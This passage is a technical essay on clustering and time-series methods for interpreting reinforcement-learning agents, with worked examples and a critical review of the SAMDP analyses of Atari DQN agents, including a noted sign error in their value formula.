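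K-means minimises the squared distance summed over all points, so the behaviour that takes up the most time steps has the most influence on the clusters. Suppose an agent lingers for 900 steps, spread evenly along a line with variance 1, and then makes a ten-step manoeuvre 5 units away at right angles to that line. With K = 2, giving the manoeuvre its own cluster leaves a total of about 900. Splitting the lingering phase in half and grouping the manoeuvre with one half leaves about 480. The second clustering therefore scores better under K-means, although an observer would want the first.

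Hierarchical clustering starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The analyst chooses how to measure the distance between groups. Single linkage uses the distance between the nearest members, complete linkage the distance between the farthest, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. The merges form a tree, which the analyst cuts at some height to get clusters. The method needs only a table of distances, so it works with any way of comparing items, including the sequence distances described below.

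Density-based methods group points that lie in crowded regions. DBSCAN has two settings, a radius ε and a minimum count. A point with at least that many points within ε, counting itself, is a core point. Core points within ε of each other join the same cluster, other points within ε of a core point join its cluster, and the rest are noise. HDBSCAN doesn't require a fixed ε. It builds a tree of the clusters that appear as the required density rises, ignores splits that only remove a few points, and keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of densities. Both methods can label points as noise, and neither needs the number of clusters, K, in advance.

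All three methods treat the data as an unordered collection. Shuffling the ten rows of the invented Mountain Car episode does not change the best K-means solution. This causes several problems when the data is a trajectory.

- When the agent moves near the border between two clusters, small fluctuations can flip the label at every step, so one smooth manoeuvre comes out as A, B, A, B.
- Density partly measures speed. With ε = 0.1 and a minimum count of 5, an agent that moves 0.02 per step in a straight line has 11 of its own steps within the radius, so a single visit makes a "crowded" region. At 0.08 per step it has only 3, and DBSCAN calls the fast manoeuvre noise unless other episodes pass the same way.
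- Single linkage and DBSCAN both join points through chains of neighbours. Consecutive steps make exactly such chains, so two quite different behaviours can end up in one cluster because the agent moved smoothly between them.
- A thousand consecutive steps contain much less information than a thousand steps from separate episodes. Any significance test that assumes independent points will overstate the evidence.

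Analysts can reduce these problems by sampling fewer steps per episode, or by requiring a dense region to contain steps from several episodes. Neither helps much if the behaviour is a sequence, such as backing up and then accelerating, because the algorithm has to compare sequences to find it.

### Dynamic time warping

Euclidean distance compares the values of two sequences at each time step, so two agents that do the same thing one step apart can look quite different. Dynamic time warping lets a value in one sequence match several consecutive values in the other. Of the matchings that keep both sequences in order, it finds the one with the smallest total distance.

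For sequences x and y, let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of matching the first i values of x to the first j values of y. Then

D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) },

with D(0, 0) = 0 and infinite cost along the other edges. The three options hold y still, hold x still, or advance both. The last entry of the table is the DTW distance.

Take x = [0, 1, 2, 2] and y = [0, 0, 1, 2].

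| | y₁ = 0 | y₂ = 0 | y₃ = 1 | y₄ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁ = 0** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| **x₂ = 1** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **x₃ = 2** | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **x₄ = 2** | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom-right entry is 0. The first value of x matches both zeros in y, the 1 matches the 1, and both 2s in x match the single 2 in y. The Euclidean distance is √(0 + 1 + 1 + 0) = √2.

So DTW treats the two sequences as identical, even though one rises a step later than the other. This is useful for grouping all the episodes in which a car backs up and then climbs, however long each part takes, but it's a bad choice when the delay matters. If the record contains only the brake signal, a robot that brakes one step after seeing an obstacle and a robot that brakes twenty steps after can have a DTW distance of zero. Adding the robot's position to the record restores some of the difference, since late braking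 happens closer to the obstacle. The analyst can also forbid matches between values more than a set number of steps apart. In the worked example, a limit of one step still gives a distance of 0, and a limit of zero removes the warping.

DTW also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The distance from [0, 1, 1, 1] to [0, 1] is 0 and from [0, 1] to [0, 2] is 1, but the distance from [0, 1, 1, 1] to [0, 2] is 3, because each of the three 1s adds a mismatch of 1. Plain K-means doesn't combine well with DTW because it averages series step by step. The mean of x and y above, for example, is [0, 0.5, 1.5, 2], which contains no 1. Hierarchical clustering, which He and colleagues used, avoids averaging.

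### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model describes a record as a series of visits to a small number of hidden states. At each time step the system is in one of K states, which nobody observes directly. The model has three parts besides the probabilities for the first step:

- hidden states z₁, z₂, …, one per time step, which serve as the cluster labels;
- a transition matrix A, in which A(j, k) is the probability of moving from state j to state k at the next step;
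- an emission model, which gives the probability of an observation xₜ in each state, for example a bell-shaped distribution with its own mean and spread.

The probability of a record together with its labels is the product of all the transition and emission probabilities. Software fits the model by alternating between estimating the labels and updating the parameters, much as K-means does. It can then compute the most probable sequence of labels. Each label depends on its neighbours as well as on the observation, which usually stops the flickering.

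In the basic model, each observation depends only on the current hidden state. This suits an agent that holds still in a few distinct postures, but not one that moves. The autoregressive form replaces each state's fixed mean with a rule for change, xₜ = Bₖxₜ₋₁ + cₖ + noise, where each hidden state k has its own matrix Bₖ and vector cₖ. A hidden state then represents a way of moving, such as "speeding up to the right", and can cover many positions. These rules describe the agent and its environment together. In Mountain Car, both the agent's push and gravity change the velocity, so a new hidden state may mean only that the slope became steeper.

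The transition matrix determines the expected length of each visit to a state. If the probability of staying in a state is a, a visit lasts exactly L steps with probability a^(L−1)(1 − a), and the average length is 1/(1 − a). Staying probabilities of 0.9 and 0.99 give averages of 10 and 100 steps. Analysts often add a prior that favours staying, which works like adding imaginary observations. If a record has 90 stays and 10 departures, adding 900 imaginary stays raises the estimate from 0.9 to 0.99.

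The prior's effect on segment length depends on how distinct the states are. Suppose two states have Gaussian observations with variance 1, and the agent briefly visits the second state before returning to the first. If a is the probability of staying in the same state, switching twice lowers the log-probability by 2 ln(a/(1 − a)), which is 4.4 for a = 0.9 and 9.2 for a = 0.99. If the means are 2 apart, each observation at the second mean adds 2 to the second state's log-likelihood relative to the first's, so the visit must last at least 3 steps to appear in the most probable labelling for a = 0.9 and 5 for a = 0.99. If the means are only 0.5 apart, it must last at least 36 or 74 steps. The prior therefore largely determines segment length for behaviours that look alike, and an analyst who chose it to get half-second segments can't report that length as a finding.

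The block Markov chains that Van Werde and colleagues applied to bison tracks use transitions differently. They assume a finite list of possible observations, each of which always belongs to the same cluster, and the chance of the next observation depends only on the current cluster and the next one. For example, the genre of the song someone is playing affects the genre of the next song, but not which song is picked within that genre. For such a model, mathematicians can give a threshold on the amount of data below which no algorithm can recover the clusters exactly and above which some algorithm succeeds. An agent's continuous states would first have to be sorted into bins, and finer bins need longer records. Modelling transitions may also be unnecessary. A simpler model that ignores the previous day could also describe the statistics of a sequence of the S&P 500 companies with the highest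 daily returns.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Three rules for choosing K are in wide use, and each favours a particular kind of cluster. The elbow rule chooses the K at which the plot of the K-means total against K flattens, so it favours a large drop in spread. The silhouette rule chooses the K with the highest average silhouette score, the measure Bergam and colleagues used to show how t-SNE exaggerates clusters. It favours compact, well-separated clusters and tends to give long, curved ones low scores. The eigenvalue-gap rule is used in spectral clustering, where the analyst links similar items in a graph and computes the eigenvalues of its Laplacian matrix, which measure how well connected the graph is. K groups with no links between them give exactly K zero eigenvalues, and K weakly linked groups give K small ones, so the rule sorts the eigenvalues in increasing order and chooses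 the K just before the largest jump. It favours groups with few links between them, whatever their shape.

We can see what the rules do when there are no clusters by applying them to a long strand of evenly spaced time steps, such as those of an agent moving at constant speed in a straight line. For the eigenvalues, we use a graph that links each step only to the next.

| K | K-means total, as a share of K = 1 | Average silhouette | Jump to the next eigenvalue |
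|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | undefined | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.63 | 3 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.59 | 5 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.57 | 7 |

The elbow falls at two or three, and the silhouette is highest at two, with a score many analysts would find encouraging. The eigenvalue jumps (in units of the first) keep growing, so that rule picks the largest K on the analyst's list. None of these three results is meaningful. The silhouette cannot be computed for K = 1 because it needs a second cluster for comparison. The gap statistic improves on the elbow by comparing the drop in within-cluster error with the drop on featureless data. Surrogate records allow the same kind of comparison for any of these scores, provided they are as smooth as the real record.

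For probabilistic models, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is another way to choose the number of clusters. It rewards a good fit and subtracts a per-parameter penalty that grows with the amount of data, and it can select a single cluster. But if the data don't match the model's assumptions, BIC often selects extra clusters to compensate, such as three bell-shaped clusters to cover one curved strand.

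### Why overlapping windows mislead K-means

One way to bring time into K-means is to cluster sliding windows of the record. The first window covers steps 1 to w, the second covers steps 2 to w + 1, and so on, so each contains a short stretch of movement. In 2005 Eamonn Keogh and Jessica Lin reported that clustering such windows is "meaningless". They found that the cluster centres from two runs on the same series differed about as much as the centres from two quite different series.

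Alexeev, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *On the clustering behavior of sliding windows*, repeated one of the best-known demonstrations, which uses artificial series of three shapes: a plateau, a ramp up with a sudden drop, and a sudden rise with a ramp down. K-means on the 30 separate examples, each 128 steps long, gave reasonable centres. When they joined the examples end to end and clustered every window of 128 steps with K = 3, all three centres were nearly sine waves, although no example in the data looks like one.

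A short example shows most of the reason why clustering overlapping windows can mislead. If an agent repeats 0, 0, 3 for a long time, its three-step windows are [0, 0, 3], [0, 3, 0] and [3, 0, 0], in equal numbers. With K = 3, K-means returns these as three separate clusters, although the agent is repeating a single behaviour. With K = 2, it must merge two of them. Every pair is equally far apart, so the three possible merges are equally good, and the random start determines which one K-means returns. One of the centres is then an average such as [0, 1.5, 1.5], a movement the agent never makes.

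The average of all the windows in this example is [1, 1, 1], a flat line. The average is flat for any data, apart from small effects at the ends of the record, because sliding the window moves every value through every position. The cluster centres, weighted by cluster size, must therefore also average to a flat line. If one centre shows a rise, the others must offset it with falls.

This constraint alone doesn't produce sine waves. In *Theoretical basis for subsequence time-series clustering*, Idé (2006) derived them from a version of the problem based on eigenvectors. Alexeev and colleagues proved a result for series whose strongest rhythm has the same period as the window, as happens when someone joins 128-step examples and uses a 128-step window. The windows are then close to being shifted copies of one another, and the directions of greatest variance are a sine and a cosine. The smaller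 the rest of the signal, the closer the centres come to pure waves. This effect is much the same as the oscillations PCA finds in smooth data.

Short windows fail differently, by producing flat centres. For 10,590 days of Apple's share price (on a logarithmic scale), 100-day windows and K = 10 produced ten nearly horizontal lines, which sort the windows by price and give no information about how the price moves. Alexeev and colleagues prove that flat centres occur for random walks of m steps, with two clusters and a close relative of K-means, when w is much smaller than the cube root of m. For a series as long as Apple's, the cube root is about 22 days. The centres were still flat at 100 days, so the effect extends well beyond the theorem's conditions.

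Long windows produce clusters that are consecutive intervals of time. In a random walk, the expected squared distance between two windows of length w is w times the number of steps between their starting points, so the best clusters in expectation are K blocks of equal length. For a 100-step episode with 40-step windows and K = 3, we can predict blocks of 20, 20 and 21 windows without looking at the data. Someone analysing an agent could easily mistake these blocks for an opening, a middle and an end.

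These results support a narrower claim than that the clustering is meaningless. Flat centres depend on which values occur in the data, though not on their order. Sine-wave centres appear only when the data have a particular rhythm. The theorems cover only two or three clusters in the flat and sine-wave cases, although Alexeev and colleagues saw the same effects with more clusters. There is some evidence that changing the procedure can help. *Useful Clustering Outcomes from Meaningful Time Series Clustering* (Chen, 2007) restricted the clustering to the region of window space that the series visits, and on 12 data sets obtained centres that kept the character of their own series.

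Keogh himself came to think that the mistake was trying to cluster everything. In *MDL-based time series clustering*, Rakthanmanon, Keogh and colleagues (2012) give the example of sign language recordings, in which the hands must move from the end of one sign to the start of the next. These movements have no meaning and vary a lot, yet they can last longer than the signs. In most of the data sets they examined, more than half of the data was filler of this kind. Agents' records surely contain filler too, such as the steps in which a robot moves its arm out of the way.

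Their alternative is to accept a cluster only if it helps compress the record. The compressed record stores a template and the differences between the template and the data. For example, storing 250 noisy points along a sloping line directly takes 1,822 bits. Storing the line takes 16 bits and the small differences take about 628, so the total falls to 643.5. Several stretches of a record form a cluster if storing one shared template and their differences from it takes fewer bits than storing each stretch separately. Everything else stays unclustered. The method allows clusters of different lengths and doesn't need the number of clusters, K, to be set in advance.

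Whether the overlapping-window problem affects a study of agents depends on what the study clusters. It doesn't affect the work of He and colleagues, who compared whole trajectories. Remman and Lekkas adapted TRACLUS, which cuts each trajectory into separate pieces, so no value passes through every position in a window. The work on Atari agents used k-means with a time window, but it also avoids the problem because it clustered single time steps and used the neighbouring steps only to help decide which cluster each one joined.

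Bauer and colleagues' robot study is the most vulnerable to these limits because it clusters overlapping windows. The theorems don't transfer directly to network outputs that UMAP has reshaped, but the short-window result suggests that the clusters may reflect the robot's average situation in each window rather than its movement. That would make a label such as "reaching for the shelf" misleading, though it wouldn't be a problem for "near the shelf". A simple check is to shuffle the steps within each window and cluster again. If the same clusters appear, they contain no information about the order of movement.

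### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

The failures described so far belong to particular methods, but there is also a limit that applies to every clustering method. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, Kleinberg (2002) proved that no method can satisfy three reasonable-sounding conditions at once. A clustering method here means any rule that takes the distances between at least two points and divides the points into groups.

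- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the clusters.
- Richness: every possible division of the points is the answer for some set of distances.
- Consistency: if distances within clusters shrink or stay the same, and distances between clusters grow or stay the same, the clusters don't change.

The proof starts from richness, which implies that the algorithm puts all the points in one cluster for some set of distances d₁, and each point in its own cluster for another set d₂. If we multiply d₂ by a small enough positive number, all its distances fall below the smallest distance in d₁. By scale invariance, the algorithm must still put each point in its own cluster. But moving from d₁ to these smaller distances only shrinks distances within a single cluster, so by consistency the algorithm must also keep all the points in one cluster, which is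 a contradiction.

Every method therefore lacks richness, scale invariance or consistency. Choosing K in advance rules out richness, because the result always has K clusters. Cutting a single-linkage tree at a fixed distance is not scale-invariant, so changing metres to centimetres can change the clusters. Cutting at a fraction of the largest merging distance, as He and colleagues did, removes the dependence on units but violates consistency. For example, suppose three tight groups of episodes lie at 0, 1 and 4 on a line, and a single-linkage tree is cut at 30% of the largest merging distance. That distance is 3, so the cut is at 0.9 and there are three clusters. If the last group moves from 4 to 10, the cut rises to 2.7 and the first two groups merge. If the far group consists of failed episodes and the other two of successful ones, a worse failure has reduced the number of successful behaviours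 the analyst counts from two to one.

The theorem leaves room for useful clustering, and its consistency condition is open to dispute. If the members of a cluster move closer together and form two tight groups, an analyst may well want to split the cluster, but consistency forbids it. The theorem does imply that clustering always involves a choice that the distances don't settle, which the analyst has to make using knowledge of the task.

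### Clustering trajectories by policy

*Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes such a choice explicitly by sorting trajectories according to the policy that produced each. Two trajectories belong together if one policy could have produced both, even if they pass through different places. The objective is to maximise

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Σₕ log P(aᵢₕ | θⱼ, sᵢₕ),

where sᵢₕ and aᵢₕ are the state and action at step h of trajectory i, θⱼ describes the policy of cluster j, and wᵢⱼ is 1 if trajectory i is in cluster j and 0 otherwise. In words, the best clustering is the one whose K policies make the recorded actions most probable. How the environment responds to an action doesn't appear, because it is the same under every policy.

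The first of its two algorithms, PG-Kmeans, replaces the centres of K-means with neural networks. It assigns trajectories to clusters at random, then alternates between training one network per cluster to imitate the actions in that cluster and moving each trajectory to the cluster whose network gives its actions the highest probability. If training always finds the best imitator, the algorithm must stop after finitely many rounds, for the same reason K-means does. In practice it took fewer than 20 rounds, but the results depended heavily on the random start, so it runs several times and keeps the run with the best objective value. It can also start with too many clusters and merge them, but the user must specify the final number.

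The second algorithm, CAAE, trains a single encoder and decoder. The encoder turns each trajectory into a short vector, and the decoder predicts the actions from that vector and the current state. A penalty pulls each vector towards the nearest of K adjustable centres. Because the decoder also receives the state, the vector only needs to hold the information missing from the state, which is which policy produced the trajectory.

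The objective can have several equally good answers. For example, a dataset of one-step trajectories might contain all four combinations of two situations, s₁ and s₂, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. One policy that always chooses a₁ and another that always chooses a₂ would together explain the data perfectly. So would a policy that chooses a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, together with one that does the reverse. If the situations are equally common, knowing a trajectory's cluster under one explanation does not help predict its cluster under the other.

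This also happened in an experiment where four experts each collected their own numbered ball, and the balls swapped places at random among four fixed positions. The algorithm almost always found four policies that each went to a fixed position, which is simpler to learn and accounts for the trajectories equally well. It recovered the numbered balls only when the starting clusters were already fairly close to that answer. Someone interpreting the clusters would have written "goes to the top left" for agents that were following the rule of collecting ball 3.

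Finding even one valid assignment of trajectories to K deterministic policies can be hard. Two trajectories that take different actions in the same state cannot come from the same deterministic policy. If each trajectory is a point and a line joins every such pair, the task is to colour the points with K colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. This is easy for two colours but NP-complete for three or more, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Real data need not resemble the worst case.

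The tests used normalised mutual information to measure how well the clusters matched the true policies, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. The first four tasks are simulated robots, each with data from a mediocre policy and an expert one. The other four are small navigation tasks. DEC is an earlier method that learns an embedding and clusters at the same time. The last column shows the results of K-means applied only to each trajectory's total reward.

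| Task | Policies | PG-Kmeans | CAAE | DEC | Reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Ant | 2 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Hopper | 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.86 |
| Diagonal | 5 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.28 | – |
| Takeball | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | – |
| Pathfollowing | 3 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.26 | – |
| Extra | 3 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.28 | – |

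Halfcheetah is a weak test because total reward alone nearly solves it. The results on Ant, Diagonal and Takeball are more convincing. An ordinary autoencoder followed by K-means scored no higher than 0.10 on any task, even though it used the same network design as CAAE, so the gain comes from CAAE's training objective. The high scores for PG-Kmeans also depend on repeated runs. On Hopper, only a quarter of single runs succeeded, compared with 80% when the algorithm kept the best of several.

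In Pathfollowing, the three policies disagree only near the start, so one network can imitate all of them with little loss, and separating them barely improves the objective. CAAE's training loss on Pathfollowing and Extra had no clear relation to cluster accuracy, so an analyst without the true labels couldn't have used it to pick out the good runs.

The method groups trajectories by the policy that produced them, but most analysts studying a single trained agent want to distinguish behaviours within one policy, such as backing up and charging the hill. All of that agent's trajectories come from the same policy, so the correct number of clusters is one. If the policy is deterministic and the networks can imitate it exactly, every way of dividing the trajectories into K clusters scores equally well. The method suits comparisons between agents, or between stages of one agent's training.

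Longer trajectories can remove some of the ambiguity. In the example with two situations, a trajectory that visited both would show which actions go together. Zhu, Fang and Zheng (2026), in *TRAIL-IRL*, prove a result of this kind for a model that separates an agent's goal from how consistently it acts. Each trajectory has one of K reward functions and one of H "temperatures". The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's long-run value and λ is the temperature. If one action is worth 1 more than another, the agent chooses it about 55 times as often at λ = 0.25 but only 2.7 times as often at λ = 1. Two agents with the same goal can therefore produce quite different trajectories, and a method that assumes a single temperature may wrongly infer that their goals differ.

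Sufficiently long trajectories determine the rewards, the temperatures and the number of each, under conditions that include a known environment with finitely many states and rewards on a standardised scale. Zhu and colleagues tried the model on 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks, for which BIC favoured four reward functions and three temperatures. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that headed southwest, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. Nobody knows the storks' true rewards, so the main check on these groups is that they agree with what biologists already believed about age and migration. A stricter check is possible for reinforcement-learning agents, because the researcher who trained them knows the reward.

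## Case studies of Atari agents' network activations

In 2016, researchers at the Technion in Israel used dimension reduction and clustering to work out what Atari-playing agents had learned. The agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN takes in the last few frames of a game and estimates, for each possible action, the total discounted reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and plays as well as it can afterwards. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate serves as the value of the state.

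Zahavy and colleagues trained DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. For each game, they recorded 120,000 states, along with the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer in each state. They used PCA to cut the 512 dimensions to 50, mainly to save computing time, and then ran t-SNE to produce a map. The DQN's inventors had already published a t-SNE map of activations in 2015, but Zahavy and colleagues went further by following episodes across the map. They built a viewer that let them see the game image behind any point, step forwards and backwards through an episode, and colour the map by features extracted from the game, such as the paddle's position or the oxygen level.

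Maps coloured by value look especially tidy, but this is weak evidence that the agent has organised its experience. Each of the network's value estimates is a weighted sum of the 512 activations in the last hidden layer, so two states with nearly the same activations must have nearly the same estimated value.

### What the researchers found by hand

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side so that the ball gets above the wall and destroys bricks from behind. Zahavy and colleagues found three neighbouring clusters in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left. In one the ball was heading for the tunnel, in another it was on the right of the screen, and in the third it was bouncing back. The value rose as fewer bricks remained in the way. Once an episode entered these clusters, it stayed until the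 tunnel was open, then left through a single point on the map to a group of clusters in which the ball was mostly above the wall. Because the clusters had a clear entrance and exit, the researchers interpreted them as an option.

The agent surely dug on the left, since the game images show it. The one-way change from "no tunnel" to "tunnel" is less informative than it looks, because bricks never come back within a screen. Any agent that opens a tunnel makes this change exactly once, whether or not it was trying to.

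It is also unclear whether the agent recognised tunnels, because an agent that had only learned to send the ball left would produce the same three clusters. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested the popular claim that Breakout agents aim at tunnels. They used a modifiable version of the game to shift the brick wall sideways, which moved the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, its saliency map should have highlighted the tunnel in its new place. The highlighting did not follow the tunnel, even when they moved the ball and paddle too. Their agent was trained with a different algorithm, and they tested saliency maps rather than clusters, so this result doesn't refute the 2016 finding.

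In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and collects divers, and has to surface for oxygen. The player loses a life by surfacing without a diver. The DQN scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts, and the map helped to show why. It separated states mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine was carrying a diver. After picking up a diver, the agent kept shooting until its oxygen was nearly gone, then surfaced to refuel. Without a diver, it hovered just below the surface and kept shooting. It never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six, and it never visited the bottom third of the screen. In the states in one region of the map, the agent surfaced too early, with plenty of oxygen left.

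These findings are useful, and a reader can check most of them by counting divers and depths in the record, without trusting the map. But one of Zahavy and colleagues' Seaquest captions, which describes a diver as "misunderstood as an enemy", can't be checked this way. Atrey and colleagues cite a claim with this wording as an example of an unfalsifiable one, since it's hard to say what observation would count against a misunderstanding. In their survey of 11 papers that used saliency maps to explain agents, only 3 of 46 claims came with further experimental evidence.

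Each Pacman cluster had a particular location and pattern of remaining bricks. The agent collected the four bonus bricks, which make the ghosts vulnerable for a short time, in a regular order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. In another cluster, it hid from the ghosts in the top-left corner. The group treated Atari games as deterministic, and the agent took a random action only 5% of the time, so many episodes probably followed much the same route. The clusters may be stages of a single learned route rather than tactics that the agent would use whenever they suited the situation.

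Some of the most practical findings concerned faults in training. In Pacman, a bonus box is worth 100 points, but the agent gave *lower* values to states in which a box was visible. This is probably because DQN training clips every reward to between −1 and 1, so the box is worth no more than an ordinary brick. The maps also showed the opening states of each game in isolated spots with wrong values. There are no earlier frames at the start of a game, so the software had used blank ones. Zahavy and colleagues suggested repeating the first frame instead. This is a good use of a map because it helped them find suspicious states, whose predicted values they could compare with the rewards that followed.

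They also suspected that the agents relied on the displayed score, because saliency maps highlighted it. In Breakout, the second screen of bricks differs from the first only in the score, and the best agents of the time stalled at around 450 of the 896 available points, roughly where the second screen begins. Atrey and colleagues later changed the displayed score in a different game, Amidar, and their agent did worse, often because it died early. So at least one agent did depend on the score, although the saliency maps hardly changed and no one could have predicted from them how much worse the agent would do.

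### From the map to a model

Finding clusters by eye is slow, and two people may draw different boundaries. The group therefore automated the process, first in a short workshop paper, *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), and then more fully in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016). The second paper acknowledges that the manual version's claim to observe skills "is not supported with any quantitative evidence".

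Their model is the semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state and the rewards. For an Atari game, that description is far too large to read. The SAMDP replaces individual states with clusters and individual actions with skills that last many steps. The result is a graph of perhaps twenty nodes, which the group drew on top of the t-SNE map, with each cluster's average game image at its node.

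The clustering uses each state's two t-SNE coordinates and value estimate, each rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Zahavy and colleagues tried other inputs, including the activations without t-SNE, and kept this combination because it was fast and gave "nice results".

To stop labels from flickering, they changed the step in which K-means assigns each point to the nearest centre. For the point xₜ, their version looks at the w steps before it and the w steps after it as well, and chooses the cluster i that minimises

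Σₛ ‖xₛ − μᵢ‖², with s running from t − w to t + w.

If x̄ₜ is the average of the 2w + 1 points in the window, the sum equals (2w + 1)‖x̄ₜ − μᵢ‖² plus a term that is the same for every cluster. So the method smooths the trajectory with a moving average and then assigns each smoothed point to the nearest centre. Suppose the centres are at 0 and 10 and the trajectory is 4, 4, 6, 4, 4. Plain K-means puts the middle step in a different cluster from its neighbours. With w = 1, the middle step becomes 4.7 and all five steps share a cluster.

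Smoothing can also create false visits. Suppose an episode jumps from 0 to 10 on the map without entering a third cluster centred at 5. With w = 2, the smoothed position is 4 at the last step before the jump and 6 at the first step after it. Both are closest to 5, so the model records a two-step visit to a cluster the agent never entered. The group discarded visits shorter than two steps, which would not remove this one. Such jumps are common on t-SNE maps, because the method tends to leave wide gaps between groups of points.

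The modified step also invalidates the usual proof that K-means terminates. The assignments depend on the smoothed points, but the centres still move to the average of the original points. The total squared distance to the centres is therefore not guaranteed to fall each round, whether measured from the original or the smoothed points.

After clustering, the model defines a skill σᵢⱼ as a move from cluster i to cluster j. It starts when the agent enters i and ends when the agent reaches j. Three quantities come straight from the record:

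- the skill's length k, the average number of steps from entering i to reaching j;
- its reward, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1)rₖ, averaged over the times the agent made the move;
- the probability Pᵢⱼ that an agent in cluster i goes to cluster j next.

Under this definition, every move between clusters is a skill. With 20 clusters there are 380 possible skills before the analyst has looked at any behaviour, so the model can't show that the agent has skills. At most, it can show that some moves are regular enough to be called skills. Baram and colleagues add that the SAMDP reveals little about what the agent does during a skill, and that they don't know whether skills with different starting points are the same behaviour.

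The group gives two reasons for using probabilities to describe a deterministic agent in a deterministic game. The agent's occasional random actions add up over a long skill, and a cluster may contain several kinds of state that lead to different places. The second reason suggests that a cluster is poor if it is hard to predict which cluster the agent will enter next. In the workshop paper, one Breakout cluster had a single main exit and a clear average image of the ball carving the left tunnel. Two others had many exits and a blurred average image, and Ben Zrihem and colleagues judged the skills in those clusters much less well defined.

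Tunnel digging appeared in every version of the analysis, which is evidence that the behaviour is robust, but the number of clusters varied. Tunnel digging corresponded to three clusters in the hand-made map, one cluster in the workshop paper, and a set of transitions among four clusters in the fuller study.

### Why the route out and the route back can merge

The analysis depends on the numbers that describe each state. Zahavy and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a maze of squares in which an agent has to reach a ball and return to its starting point. The state is (x, y, b), where x and y are the agent's coordinates and b is 0 before it reaches the ball and 1 afterwards.

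If the analyst clusters by x and y alone, the two journeys overlap. A corridor the agent uses in both directions becomes one cluster, with some steps leading towards the ball and others away from it, and the graph seems to show an agent that can't decide where to go. The researchers instead used a representation φ that leaves the outward journey as it is and reflects the return journey in the far wall:

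φ = (x, y) if b = 0, and (2L − x, y) if b = 1,

where L is the width of the maze. In a maze 10 squares wide, an agent at x = 3 stays at 3 on the way out but moves to 17 on the way back. If the ball is at the far wall, the outward journey ends at 10 and the return journey starts there, so the whole trip unrolls into one long path. Clusters along the path then line up with the agent's skills.

Adding b as a third coordinate would probably not have been enough. At any square, the outward and return states would differ by only 1, the same as a single step along the corridor, while the two ends of the maze differ by 10. K-means with a few clusters would still divide the maze into regions and mix the two directions. To separate them, the data must include information that distinguishes the directions, and that information must have enough weight in the distance.

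The reflection works because its designers already knew the answer. For Atari, the group claims that the DQN learns a suitable representation by itself. The Seaquest map offers some support, because states with and without a diver appear in different regions even though they differ by only a few pixels.

### A sign error in the value formula

The SAMDP assigns its own value to each cluster, and the researchers compared these values with the DQN's estimates. The value of a cluster should equal the reward from the next skill plus the discounted value of the cluster it leads to. In matrix form, this is the Bellman equation

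v = r + γ^k P v,

where r is the vector of skill rewards. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γ^k P)v = r, so

v = (I − γ^k P)⁻¹ r.

All three papers print a plus sign instead, v = (I + γ^k P)⁻¹ r. This solves v = r − γ^k P v, which subtracts the discounted future value. For two clusters that always lead to each other, with a reward of 1 per skill and γ^k = 0.9, the correct formula gives each cluster a value of 10, while the printed one gives 0.53.

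The plus sign is probably a misprint that the group copied from one paper to the next. They report that the model's values closely match the DQN's, which would be very unlikely with an error of this size. Anyone who reimplements the method from the papers should use the minus sign and, since skills differ in length, apply the discount separately to each entry of P.

### Choosing one model out of many

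The workshop paper used K = 20 and w = 2 and kept the model with the lowest entropy from 160 clustering runs. The later version searched over K from 15 to 25 and w from 1 to 7, and scored each of the 77 combinations by four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Value error | ‖v − v_SAMDP‖ / ‖v‖, where v is the DQN's average value in each cluster | clusters whose values fit the observed rewards and transitions |
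| Inertia | the K-means total of squared distances | compact clusters on the map |
| Intensity factor | how often the agent changes cluster compared with how often it stays | long visits |
| Entropy | −Σᵢ \|Cᵢ\| Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, where \|Cᵢ\| is the size of cluster i | a predictable next cluster |

To combine the four criteria, the group ranked all the models on each one, then checked the top model in each list, the top two, and so on until one model appeared in all four lists. This picks the model whose worst rank is best. The criteria conflict. Baram and colleagues found that short windows gave compact clusters with complicated transitions, while long windows gave less compact clusters with simpler transitions.

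The group chose the range for K to suit readers, because they found models outside it either too cumbersome or too simple to analyse. That's a reasonable way to choose a diagram, but it means that "about twenty" doesn't measure how many things the agent does.

### How much the agreement is worth

To test the chosen model, the researchers built 10,000 models from random clusters, and none scored better on any criterion. As a significance test, this gives a p-value of about 1 in 10,000.

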